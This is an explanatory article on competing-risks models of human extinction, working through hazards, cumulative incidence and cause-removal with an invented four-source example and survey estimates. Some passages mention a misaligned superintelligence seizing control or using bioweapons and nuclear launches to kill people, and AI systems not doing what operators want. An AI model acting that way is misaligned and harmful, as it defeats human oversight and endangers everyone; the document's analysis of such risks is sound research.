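# Competing-Risks Models of Extinction from AI, Nuclear, Biological and Natural Hazards

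## Several possible causes of one extinction

Artificial intelligence, a nuclear war, an engineered disease or an asteroid might each cause human extinction, but once one of them has, the others no longer can. Competing-risks models are statistical models of situations like this, where any of several causes could produce an outcome and only the earliest does. Medical statisticians use them for patients who could die of any of several diseases. A few economists and risk researchers have applied the same mathematics to humanity, although it is a single case and its extinction has not been observed.

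A source is a named cause of extinction that accounts for part of the total risk. Sources can be natural, such as a supervolcanic eruption, or human-made, such as nuclear war. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists misaligned superintelligence alongside these as an emerging threat. A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend.

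### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans remain. Much of the literature concerns a wider class of disaster, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes futures in which people survive. In one kind, which Bostrom calls a "crunch", human life continues in some form but can never develop into anything much greater. For example, a civilisation might exhaust its resources and never be able to industrialise again. It is also at least arguable that, on Bostrom's wording, human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if machines made by humans carried on a flourishing civilisation.

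Most of the models treat extinction and existential catastrophe as the same thing. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) uses the wider term in its title but models extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under advanced AI, has existential risk in its subtitle but an extinction hazard in its equations. This makes little difference to the algebra, since both outcomes are final. It matters more when causes compete, because extinction rules out every later catastrophe, whereas people living through a crunch could still die in a nuclear war. The assumption that the first catastrophe prevents the rest is therefore strictly true of extinction, but it holds for existential catastrophe only if we agree to count the first loss of the future and ignore whatever follows.

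### Hazard and survival

The basic quantity is the hazard, the rate at which extinction occurs given survival so far. Let T be the date of extinction. The hazard at time t is the probability that T falls in a short interval after t, given that humanity has reached t, divided by the length of the interval. Conditioning on survival matters because the chance that humanity ends in the thirtieth century could be tiny even if the hazard in that century is high, since humanity may be unlikely to survive until then.

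Hazards here are per century. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed one. At a hazard of 2 per century, extinction comes after fifty years on average and has an 86% probability of coming within a century.

The survival probability S(t) is the probability that T is later than t. Under a constant hazard λ, each short interval of length dt removes a fraction λ dt of whatever survival probability is left, so dS/dt = −λS. Starting from S(0) = 1, the solution is

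S(t) = exp(−λt).

If the hazard changes over time, the integral of the hazard from 0 to t replaces λt, and nothing else changes. The hazard λ is constant if, for example, disasters strike at a steady rate and each has the same chance of killing everyone. It then equals the rate multiplied by that chance. A type of disaster that occurs once every two centuries on average and has a one-in-fifty chance of causing extinction contributes 0.01 per century to the hazard.

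The expected remaining lifetime is the area under the survival curve, which is 1/λ for a constant hazard λ. Under a constant hazard, a species has the same expected remaining lifetime after ten thousand years as it had at the start, unlike a person, whose body wears out with age. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the formula to estimate roughly that natural risks alone leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years, perhaps millions, and that nuclear and biological weapons cut this by one or two orders of magnitude. The average makes the prospects look somewhat better than they are, because a few very long futures raise it. The chance of extinction before the expected date is 63%, whatever the value of λ.

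Many authors prefer to state a risk per century, r, meaning the probability of extinction during a century that humanity enters alive. Surviving N centuries means surviving each in turn, so the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

A 10% risk of extinction per century comes to 65% over ten centuries. Adding the risks would give 100%, which is wrong because it counts the tenth century's risk in full even if humanity never reaches that century. The probability of extinction in a century, r, is related to the hazard rate per century, λ, by r = 1 − exp(−λ). For small risks the two are almost equal. The difference is negligible at 0.001 but worth tracking by 0.2.

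### From smallpox to the species

If a patient with a weak heart and a slow cancer dies of a heart attack in March, the cancer cannot kill the patient in June, however advanced it was. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock define competing risks as several possible events, where the occurrence of one prevents the others. The patient's chance of dying of cancer therefore depends on the state of the heart as well as on the cancer.

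John Graunt compared the risks of dying from various diseases in London as early as 1662, which the survey *Mathematical epidemiology* counts as the first approach to a theory of the subject. Later writers return to a calculation by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who asked how much longer people would live if smallpox disappeared. In the eighteenth century the disease killed roughly one person in thirteen. Doctors could prevent it by inoculation, which meant deliberately giving a healthy child a mild case, at a small risk of death. Colleagues read Bernoulli's memoir to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in the spring of 1760, as Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002) recount in *Daniel Bernoulli’s epidemiological model revisited*, and it was printed in 1766. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) gives most of it in English, with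 a modern introduction.

Bernoulli began with the astronomer Edmund Halley's table of the number of people alive at each age in Breslau, and extended it back to 1,300 newborns. The table did not separate smallpox from other causes of death, so Bernoulli assumed that, at every age, smallpox each year infects one in eight of those who have not yet had it and kills one in eight of those it infects.

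Smallpox kills 17 of the 1,300 children in their first year, and 1,000 are alive at the end of it. Without smallpox, 1,017 would be alive. Other diseases kill 133 of every 1,000 children during the second year, and the 17 who escaped smallpox would face the same risk, so about 135 of the 1,017 would die. Bernoulli repeated this correction for each later year. By age 24, smallpox has killed 98 of the original 1,300, but abolishing it would leave only 80 more alive at that age because other causes would have killed the other 18.

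Removing smallpox, which caused about 8% of deaths, raises average lifespan by about 12%, from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. The gain exceeds 8% because smallpox mostly killed children. A cause's share of deaths therefore does not measure the benefit of removing it.

Jean le Rond d'Alembert attacked the paper that November. *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021) reports his complaint that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it vary with age, and his doubt that average lifespan was the right thing to compare. A father deciding whether to inoculate his son must weigh a small risk of killing him within weeks against protection from a death that might come years later, and an average over the whole population does not settle that choice. D'Alembert also produced a more general method, which divides the deaths from one cause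 at each age by the number alive at that age to get the hazard from that cause, then removes that hazard from the survival curve. The method does not depend on immunity or infection, and Dietz and Heesterbeek note that Karn later used it to compute life tables without cancer, tuberculosis or heart disease.

Both methods share the weakness of assuming that removing one cause leaves the risks from the others unchanged. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, call this the central criticism of such calculations. They think the assumption may be reasonable for industrial parts but will rarely be true of people. The assumption is hardly safer for states and their weapons.

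Much of the modern theory exists to prevent the mistake of treating a patient who died of something else as though the patient had dropped out of the study. Putter and colleagues demonstrate the mistake using data on 329 men from a cohort study of HIV in Amsterdam. They estimated the probability of an AIDS diagnosis, and separately the probability that a more dangerous form of the virus appeared, each time treating the other event as a dropout. After thirteen years the two estimates were 0.567 and 0.496. These sum to more than one, which is impossible because only one of the events can come first. Among 156,245 Danish patients with a clot in a vein, Sørensen and colleagues found that the same mistake raised the estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death from 23.5% to 30.7%.

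Gott's well-known estimate of how long humanity will last does not consider causes of extinction. His argument, which *Theories and Models* reviews, is that people today are probably not observing their species at the very start or very end of its existence. He concluded with 95% confidence that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Sandberg explicitly included the hazard and the survival curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also separates causes. It treats the probability of avoiding extinction as the product of the probabilities of avoiding it from engineered pandemics and from everything else, then solves for the second probability. Based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, this gives a 0.9% chance of extinction before 2100 from everything else.

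The most elaborate attempt, by Sepulveda-Jimenez, estimates the probability that civilisation collapses unrecoverably within a thousand years. It treats collapse as distinct from extinction and compares three models, one of which is a competing-risks model with rates per century. The median probability ranges from about 0.01 to about 0.49, and almost all of that spread comes from the choice of model. Only the natural background rate has an empirical basis. Bernoulli could check assumptions about smallpox against burial lists from several cities, but no comparable data exist for AI.

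### State risks, transition risks and a standing example

A state risk accumulates for as long as some condition lasts. Asteroids are the usual example, because each additional year on a planet they can hit adds a little to the total risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the natural risk from all sources at about 0.0001% per year. A transition risk is a danger that humanity faces once, while passing from one condition to another. The arrival of the first superintelligent AI is a common example in this literature. A state risk appears on a survival curve as a steady decline, while Sandberg represents a transition as a single downward step. A transition with a 10% chance of extinction multiplies every later survival probability by 0.9.

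Constant hazards are easier to follow than hazards that change in steps, and four are enough to show how the models behave. The figures below are invented.

| Source | Hazard per century |
|---|---|
| AI | 0.12 |
| Biological | 0.05 |
| Nuclear | 0.02 |
| Natural | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.191 |

The total hazard is the sum of the four, or 0.191 per century. The probability of surviving one century is therefore exp(−0.191), or 0.826, and the risk of extinction is about 17%. That is close to the one in six that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020), although Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe in the wide sense. The expected remaining lifetime is 1/0.191 centuries, roughly 520 years. The cumulative risk reaches 32% after two centuries, 62% after five and 85% after ten.

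The natural hazard is on the high side, because alone it would give humanity 100,000 years, less than the few hundred thousand that *The Economics of p(doom)* treats as a probable minimum. The constant 0.12 for AI implies that the danger never passes, however long humanity lives with the technology, whereas many people regard AI as a transition risk rather than a state risk.

Given hazards like these, we can ask how large the total risk is over a given period and which source is likely to strike first. It is harder to answer Bernoulli's question of how much longer humanity would last if it could remove one source entirely while the others remained.

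## Adding the hazards and dividing the total among causes

The four hazards in the standing example are cause-specific hazards, meaning that each is a rate of extinction from one source. Let D be the source that ends humanity. The cause-specific hazard of source k at time t is

λ_k(t) = Pr(t ≤ T < t + dt and D = k, given T ≥ t) / dt

for a very short interval dt. The condition T ≥ t requires humanity to have survived every source up to t, and not only source k.

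### Why the hazards add up

If humanity goes extinct during the interval, some source must be responsible, and only one source can come first. Extinction from AI in that interval and extinction from nuclear war in that interval are thus events that cannot both happen. The probability that one of several such events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Dividing by dt gives

λ(t) = λ_1(t) + λ_2(t) + … + λ_K(t),

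where K is the number of sources and λ(t) is the total hazard. The proof takes one line in a set of lecture notes by Rodríguez (2001), *Competing Risks*, and it rests only on the requirement that each failure has one and only one cause. Two sources might act together, for example if a state losing a nuclear war released an engineered disease and neither disaster would have killed everyone without the other. Rodríguez deals with such cases by treating the combination as a further type of failure. In the standing example that would mean a fifth row in the table, for extinction from war and disease together.

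The hazards add even if the sources are not independent. Suppose that a war between great powers would raise the nuclear hazard to 0.4 per century and the biological hazard to 0.3. Together they would contribute 0.7 to the total during the war, compared with 0.07 in peacetime in the standing example. If nobody knows whether the war will come, each hazard is an average over the futures in which humanity has survived so far, some with a war and some without. Averaging preserves sums, so the two average hazards still add up to their combined contribution to the total.

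The hazards need to be defined carefully. An estimate of how often nuclear war would cause extinction in a world that had never developed biological weapons might be accurate, but it belongs in this sum only if the nuclear hazard is the same in our world.

### The probability that a source comes first

AI can end humanity in the seventh century from now only if humanity reaches the seventh century. More generally, the probability of surviving until time u is S(u), and the probability that source k then strikes within the next short interval du is λ_k(u) du. The product of the two is the probability of extinction from source k in that interval. Adding up the intervals from 0 to t gives the cumulative incidence of source k:

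F_k(t) = ∫ λ_k(u) S(u) du, with u running from 0 to t.

The other sources enter this formula through S(u), which depends on the total hazard. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) makes the same point about cancer patients. A patient's probability of dying of the cancer also depends on the hazard from other events, because only patients who have had none of these events are still at risk.

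Adding the incidences of all the sources replaces λ_k(u) in the integral with the total hazard λ(u). Since λ(u)S(u) du is the survival probability lost in each short interval, the integral equals the total lost between 0 and t, which is 1 − S(t). The incidences therefore add up to the total probability of extinction by time t. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) states this identity for any number of causes. The identity, like the additivity of hazards, holds whether or not the sources are independent.

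With constant hazards, S(u) is exp(−λu), and its integral from 0 to t is (1 − exp(−λt))/λ. Multiplying by λ_k gives

F_k(t) = (λ_k/λ)(1 − exp(−λt)).

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the probability that any source ends humanity by time t, and λ_k/λ is the share due to source k. *Nonparametric competing risks analysis using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART)* (2018) uses this formula for a test case with two causes of failure, and gives λ_k/λ as its limit as t grows.

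In the standing example, AI supplies 0.12 of the total hazard of 0.191, a share of 62.8%. The total risk over one century is 17.4%, and AI's incidence is 62.8% of that, or 10.9%. The biological incidence is 4.6%, the nuclear 1.8% and the natural a little under 0.1%. Over ten centuries the total risk is 85.2% and AI's incidence is 53.5%. AI's incidence never exceeds 62.8% over any period, because another hazard causes extinction first in the remaining futures.

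AI's share stays at 62.8% over every period only because the hazards keep the same proportions to one another. If the proportions change, the share also depends on timing. Suppose AI's hazard were 0.24 per century for the first five centuries and zero for the next five, with the other three hazards unchanged. The AI hazard accumulated over ten centuries would still be 1.2, and the total risk would still be 85.2%, but AI's incidence would rise to 60.9%. If the dangerous five centuries came second, AI's incidence would be only 42.7%, because another source might already have caused extinction before AI became dangerous. A danger concentrated in the near future therefore accounts for more of the total than its accumulated hazard suggests. This matters particularly for AI because many people expect most of its danger to come early.

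### What each source would do alone

The stand-alone probability of a source is the probability that it would end humanity by a given date if no other source existed. With a constant hazard it is

1 − exp(−λ_k t).

If AI were the only hazard, the probability that it would end humanity would be 11.3% over one century and 69.9% over ten. With the other hazards included, AI's incidence is 10.9% over one century and 53.5% over ten. The ten-century difference of about 16 percentage points is the probability that another hazard ends humanity first when AI would otherwise have done so within that period.

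Putter and colleagues show why the stand-alone probability is never smaller than the cumulative incidence. Both come from the same integral, except that the stand-alone probability uses the probability of surviving source k alone, while the cumulative incidence uses the probability of surviving every source. Surviving every source is never more likely than surviving one, so the incidence is at most equal to the stand-alone probability, and equals it only if there are no competing sources. For small risks the gap is roughly λ_k(λ − λ_k)t²/2. It grows at first with the square of the period, so it hardly matters over one century here but matters a great deal over ten.

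The table below gives all the figures for ten centuries. The last column is from a calculation further on, with AI's hazard set to zero and the others unchanged.

| Source | Cumulative incidence | Stand-alone probability | Cumulative incidence without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 53.5% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Biological | 22.3% | 39.3% | 35.8% |
| Nuclear | 8.9% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Natural | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
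| Sum, before rounding | 85.2% | 128.3% | 50.8% |

The four stand-alone probabilities add up to 128%. The total can exceed 100% because some futures count toward more than one probability. If AI would cause extinction in the third century and an engineered disease would do so in the eighth, that future counts toward both, even though humanity would already be extinct by the eighth. Over a long enough period, each probability would approach 100% and their sum would approach 400%.

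Multiplying the chances of survival converts the stand-alone probabilities into the correct total. Over ten centuries, the chance of surviving each source alone is 30.1% for AI, 60.7% for biological, 81.9% for nuclear and 99.0% for natural hazards. The product is 14.8%, so the total probability of extinction is 85.2%. The product cannot be used to divide this total among causes because it contains no information about which source came first.

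Both quantities have several names. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) distinguishes the risk "without elimination of competing events", which statisticians also call the crude risk or the subdistribution function, from the risk with those events eliminated, or net risk. Rodríguez points out that demographers use "net" inconsistently and recommends "cause-deleted" for a probability calculated with the other causes deleted. In this subject, crude risk is called cumulative incidence and net risk is called stand-alone probability.

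The formula for the stand-alone probability assumes that AI's cause-specific hazard would be the same in a world with no other dangers. The incidence formula does not need this assumption. The hazard is defined for futures in which humanity has survived every danger so far, and removing the other dangers leaves it unchanged if the sources are independent, but not in general. Rodríguez proves that no record of when failures happened and what caused them can show whether the assumption is true. It is even harder to test for extinction, because no such record exists.

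### Treating other deaths as dropouts

Treating patients who died of something else as dropouts inflated the estimates from the Amsterdam HIV data, because it gives a stand-alone probability instead of an incidence. This mistake usually comes from using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method of drawing a survival curve when some patients leave a study early. At each death, the method multiplies the survival probability so far by the fraction of patients under observation who did not die. Patients who move away or are still in the study when it ends are censored, which means they stop counting towards later fractions. Censoring works if the patients who remain are a fair guide to what later happens to those who left.

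Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, followed 16,237 people in Ontario for five years after a hospital admission for heart failure. Of these, 5,970 died of cardiovascular causes and 4,245 of other causes. If researchers treat the 4,245 as censored, one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular death of 43.0%. The cumulative incidence is 36.8%, which here matches the proportion of patients who died of cardiovascular causes (5,970 of 16,237).

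Austin and colleagues stress that the error arises even if the causes of death are independent. In that case, 43.0% would be a sensible estimate of how many patients would die of cardiovascular causes if nothing else could kill them, but a doctor advising a patient with heart failure rarely wants to know that. Putter and colleagues add that the bias is worse when competing causes of death are more common.

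Censoring is nevertheless the right way to estimate a cause-specific hazard. The hazard compares deaths from one cause with the number of people still alive, which excludes anyone who has died of another cause. Rodríguez shows that the statistical problem splits into a separate one for each cause, and that each is the same problem a researcher would get by treating all other failures as censored. The mistake is to then turn one hazard into a probability without including the others.

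That step is just as easy to get wrong for extinction. An analyst who models only AI and another who models only nuclear war will each produce a stand-alone probability. With hazards like those in the standing example, adding the stand-alone probabilities for all four sources over one century gives 18.3% instead of the correct 17.4%, an error much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Over ten centuries, the sum is 128%, which is impossible for a probability.

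### Removing AI

The equivalent of Bernoulli's smallpox calculation sets AI's hazard to zero and assumes the other hazards do not change. The total hazard falls from 0.191 to 0.071 per century. The probability of extinction within ten centuries is then 1 − exp(−0.71), or 50.8%.

Removing the AI hazard lowers the total by 34 percentage points, from 85.2%, although AI's incidence was 53.5%. The other 19 points shift to the remaining sources, with the biological incidence rising from 22.3% to 35.8%, the nuclear from 8.9% to 14.3% and the natural from 0.4% to 0.7%. For the same reason, abolishing smallpox in Bernoulli's table saved fewer people than smallpox had killed.

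Removing AI makes extinction from the biological hazard more likely, even though that hazard stays at 0.05 per century, because humanity is around for longer. It survives for an average of 4.46 of the ten centuries with all four sources at work, and 7.16 without AI. A source can cause extinction only while people are alive, so the incidence of a source with a constant hazard is that hazard multiplied by the average survival time within the period. For the biological hazard, the incidence is 0.05 × 4.46 = 22.3% with AI and 0.05 × 7.16 = 35.8% without it.

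The fall in the total also has a simple form. It is

exp(−0.71) × (1 − exp(−1.2)) = 0.492 × 0.699 = 0.344.

The first factor is the probability that humanity survives the other three sources for ten centuries, and the second is AI's stand-alone probability. Removing AI lets humanity survive the ten centuries only in futures where AI would have caused extinction and no other source would have. In the other futures where AI comes first, another source would have caused extinction later in the same period, so removing AI only delays it.

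Removing a source can therefore lower the total by at most that source's incidence, provided that the other hazards stay the same or rise. How close the reduction comes to that limit depends on the period. Over one century, removing AI lowers the total by 10.5 points, nearly all of its 10.9% incidence. The reduction peaks at 35 points a little after eight centuries, then shrinks. Over fifty centuries, AI's incidence is 62.8%, but removing it lowers the total by less than 3 points, from almost 100% to about 97%. Removing AI would still give humanity much more time, which the probability of extinction by a fixed date does not measure.

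The assumption that the other hazards stay the same is hard to defend for AI. Worlds that had made AI safe, banned it or never invented it would all have an AI hazard of zero, but there is little reason to think they would face the same danger from disease or war. The 50.8% figure applies if removing the AI hazard leaves the others unchanged, so any proposal for reducing the danger from AI needs its own estimate of its effect on the other three hazards.

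### When incidence and danger move in opposite directions

A source's incidence can rise even if its hazard falls. Suppose humanity eliminated the AI hazard and also reduced the biological hazard from 0.05 to 0.04 per century. The biological incidence over ten centuries would still rise, from 22.3% to 29.9%. Someone who judged the effort to reduce the biological hazard by the probability of extinction from disease would wrongly conclude that it had backfired.

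Putter and colleagues construct a similar case to explain a result from their HIV data. They imagine 10,000 people with the ordinary version of a gene and 10,000 with a protective version. In each round, 30% of the ordinary group develop AIDS and another 30% develop the more dangerous form of the virus, counting only people who had neither when the round began. The protective version reduces the rate for the dangerous virus by a tenth and the rate for AIDS by two thirds. After one round, the dangerous virus has appeared in 3,000 people in the ordinary group and 2,700 in the protected group. But 6,300 protected people are still free of both, compared with 4,000 in the ordinary group, so the second round adds 1,701 cases of the dangerous virus in the protected group and only 1,200 in the ordinary group. The protected group now has more cases in total, 4,401 to 4,200, even though its rate was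 lower in both rounds.

The opposite can also happen, and it is more misleading. If the nuclear hazard rose from 0.02 to 0.12 per century, AI's incidence over ten centuries would fall from 53.5% to 39.0%, even though AI would be exactly as dangerous as before and the total risk would have risen to 94.6%. A forecast of the probability that AI causes extinction would correctly go down, but this would not reflect progress on AI safety.

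The Fine–Gray model, which is popular in medical statistics, runs into this problem because it was designed to describe incidence. *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* explains that Fine and Gray developed the model because a factor that raises one cause-specific hazard does not always raise the incidence from that cause. They instead modeled the subdistribution hazard, which is the rate at which F_k(t) grows, divided by 1 − F_k(t). The cause-specific hazard divides the same rate by S(t), so it counts only futures in which humanity is still alive as at risk, whereas the subdistribution hazard also counts those in which another source has already caused extinction. In the standing example, the biological subdistribution hazard starts at 0.05 per century and falls below 0.01 after ten centuries, although the danger from disease to a surviving humanity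 stays constant.

This definition is useful for prediction because the subdistribution hazard of one cause is enough to calculate that cause's incidence, with no separate model for the others. A hospital can use it to predict how many patients with given characteristics will die of heart disease within five years. It is a poor guide to what causes a disease or death, because anything that makes one kind of death more common will seem to protect against the rest. Among the heart-failure patients in Ontario, cancer appeared to reduce cardiac death, with a subdistribution hazard ratio of 0.82, while the cause-specific hazard ratio was 0.96, close to no effect. The two ratios differed because cancer raised the hazard of non-cardiac death by 85%, and patients who died of other causes could no longer die of heart disease. Austin and colleagues therefore recommend the Fine–Gray model for prognosis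 and suggest that cause-specific hazards may be more appropriate for studying what causes a disease.

Paul Allison makes the case more forcefully in *For causal analysis of competing risks*, published by Statistical Horizons. Allison simulated 10,000 cases with two possible events, A and B, and a variable that affected only B. The Fine–Gray model estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the variable cut the rate of A by about 19%, although the true effect was zero. A model of the cause-specific hazard correctly gave an estimate near zero. Allison then added a hidden factor that influenced both events. Both methods now gave biased estimates, and the Fine–Gray estimates were mostly worse. Modeling cause-specific hazards therefore does not correct for an omitted common cause.

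Even for prediction, the Fine–Gray model is safest when used for only one cause. Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter (2024), in *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine–Gray models*, warn that fitting it separately to each cause can produce incidences that add up to more than one. They cite an analysis of cardiovascular and other deaths in which this happened for 5% of patients at five years. They prefer to model the cause-specific hazards and calculate the incidences from those. The standing example does the same, using one survival curve for every incidence, and the incidences always add up to the total risk.

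## What a probability assigned to one source means

Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten. People usually shorten a figure like that to "10% from AI", which is ambiguous. It could be a cumulative incidence, which allows for the other hazards, or a stand-alone probability, which assumes AI is the only hazard. It could also attribute 10 percentage points of the total risk to AI, including its share of the risk from disasters that also required a pathogen or a missile.

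If Ord's entries are stand-alone probabilities for independent sources with constant hazards, AI's cumulative incidence is 9.6%, only slightly below its stand-alone 10%. The figure can change much more depending on how we assign blame for disasters with more than one cause.

A source's share of the total risk is another kind of figure. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 76 forecasters gave a 2% chance to a question by lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The forecast was 27% on a linked question about whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. The 27% is conditional on a catastrophe occurring, so quoting it as the probability of an AI catastrophe would be badly wrong.

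### Pathogens designed with AI and wars begun by machines

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone, or an automated launch system mistakes a radar fault for an attack and starts a nuclear war that nobody survives. It is not obvious whether either extinction counts as "from AI".

A RAND researcher writing in Scientific American in 2025 treated both as ways AI might cause extinction. The researcher concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, but considered engineered disease a more serious threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, and AI could help to spread them. The prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has narrower rules. It excludes disasters in which AI was merely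 a research assistant, but includes those in which a person told an AI to cause a disaster and left the details to it. Under these rules, the terrorists' pathogen would not count as an AI disaster if they did the planning, but the mistaken launch presumably would.

The simplest rule is to classify an extinction by its final cause, meaning whatever kills people. Extinction by a pathogen then counts as biological and extinction by a nuclear launch as nuclear, even if an AI caused it. This rule leaves almost nothing in the AI category, because a misaligned superintelligence would need some means of killing people. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the arguments in a 2022 forecasting tournament lists bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains among the proposed means of extinction by AI.

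Assigning each extinction to its first cause puts both test cases under AI. Mortality statistics similarly record the disease that began the chain of events leading to a death. But it can be hard to tell where the chain begins. Two rival states may have automated their launch systems because each feared the other would do so first, in which case the rivalry came before the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms, such as weaker testing or earlier deployment, and is not a separate initiating event. In practice, the rule has to assign an extinction to the earliest cause on the list being used, so the result depends on which causes its writers included.

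A joint category avoids the choice by giving AI-designed disease and AI-started nuclear war their own rows, as Rodríguez does for failures with combined causes. To compare the rules, suppose that 0.02 of the standing example's biological hazard comes from pathogens designed with AI, and 0.005 of its nuclear hazard from wars started by automated systems. Like the example's other figures, these are invented. The table gives cumulative incidences over one century.

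| Source | Final cause | First cause | Joint category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.9% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Biological | 4.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Nuclear | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| AI and biological | – | – | 1.8% |
| AI and nuclear | – | – | 0.5% |
| Natural | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Any of the three rules is coherent if all the specialists follow it when estimating their own subjects. But if the AI specialist attributes extinction to its first cause and the others attribute it to its final cause, the total includes the mixed cases twice. The hazards then sum to 0.216 instead of 0.191, and the risk over a century appears to be 19.4%.

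The joint category is the most useful of the three for deciding what to do. Whether the terrorists could have designed their pathogen without AI is a question of evidence. If they could not, perfect safeguards on AI would remove a hazard of 0.145, perfect defences against disease would remove 0.05, and perfect control of nuclear weapons would remove 0.02. These reductions add up to 0.215, more than the 0.19 the three sources contribute in total, because either of two safeguards could prevent each mixed case. Shares of blame measured this way need not add up to 100%. Splitting each mixed case evenly between its causes would make them do so, but it would understate how much hazard either safeguard could remove.

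Ord's one in ten has the same ambiguity. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary from 2020, lists five things that "unaligned AI" might cover:

- systems that do not try to do what their operators want
- systems that try, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator
- systems that pursue what people believe they value, when their real values are different
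- systems that do harm as a by-product, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord mostly discusses an AI that seizes control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power as "other threats". If Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers only a seizure of control, the estimate for all these threats from AI together should be higher. MichaelA doubts that Ord left out the other threats because they were negligible, since the same table includes a risk of one in a billion.

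### Vulnerabilities and the "other" category

A more basic criticism is that lists of named hazards leave out the condition of the society they strike. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how failures can compound. Damage to infrastructure interrupts communications, poor communications weaken coordination, economic losses slow repairs, and unreliable information makes it harder for people to act together. Several disturbances that a society could manage one at a time might overwhelm it if they coincided. Sienicki and Sienicki do not try to show that this is likelier than a single direct blow. The essay collection *The Era of Global Risk* has a chapter on ecological breakdown and another on military AI as a "contributor" to catastrophic risk, and neither subject fits neatly under a single named hazard.

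A model can, however, include an "other" category. Adding up hazards requires only that every extinction belongs to exactly one row, and a row for everything else ensures this. Ord has two such rows, assigning about one in 50 to other human-made risks (dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments) and about one in 30 to human-made risks that nobody has foreseen. Together they account for more than a quarter of the sum of the entries. An unforeseen compound failure could be counted in these rows too.

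This makes the arithmetic work but only partly answers the criticism, because many vulnerabilities are not additional ways to go extinct. Suppose food reserves shrink, and this doubles the chance that a nuclear war or a pandemic kills everyone. In the standing example, the biological hazard rises to 0.10, the nuclear hazard rises to 0.04, and the risk over a century goes from 17.4% to 23.0%. The entire increase appears in those two rows, and an "other" row would not change. The total is right if the people estimating the two rows knew about the smaller reserves. But a government using the table to set its priorities would see a problem with disease and weapons, even if the cheapest remedy might be to store more grain.

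Expected losses, like cause-specific hazards, add up across domains even when the domains are not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki require that each loss be counted only once and that each estimate be for the domain as it exists alongside the others.

The size of the "other" category is also very hard to check. Ord's figure for unforeseen risks is about 33 times his figure for nuclear war. MichaelA found the estimates for both residual categories surprisingly high relative to the others, but had no firm argument for different numbers. Setting the category at zero would be odd, since nobody before the 1930s could have listed nuclear weapons.

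### Estimates by source

Few people have estimated the probability of every hazard on the list. At a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally asked participants for their probabilities of human extinction before 2100. The median answer was 19% overall, 5% for superintelligent AI and 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology. Ord's 2020 table is one person's judgement, although a well-informed one, and refers to existential catastrophe by about 2120.

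For the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Clancy (2024) describes the procedure in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed groups, and finally saw what other groups had concluded. They could revise their answers at each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. The tournament's definition of "extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000.

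The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the newest forecast that separates AI risk from total risk. It is based on a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and did not divide the non-AI risk by source.

| Who and when | Outcome | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear war | All causes |
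|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI advances rapidly | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% | – | – | 15% |

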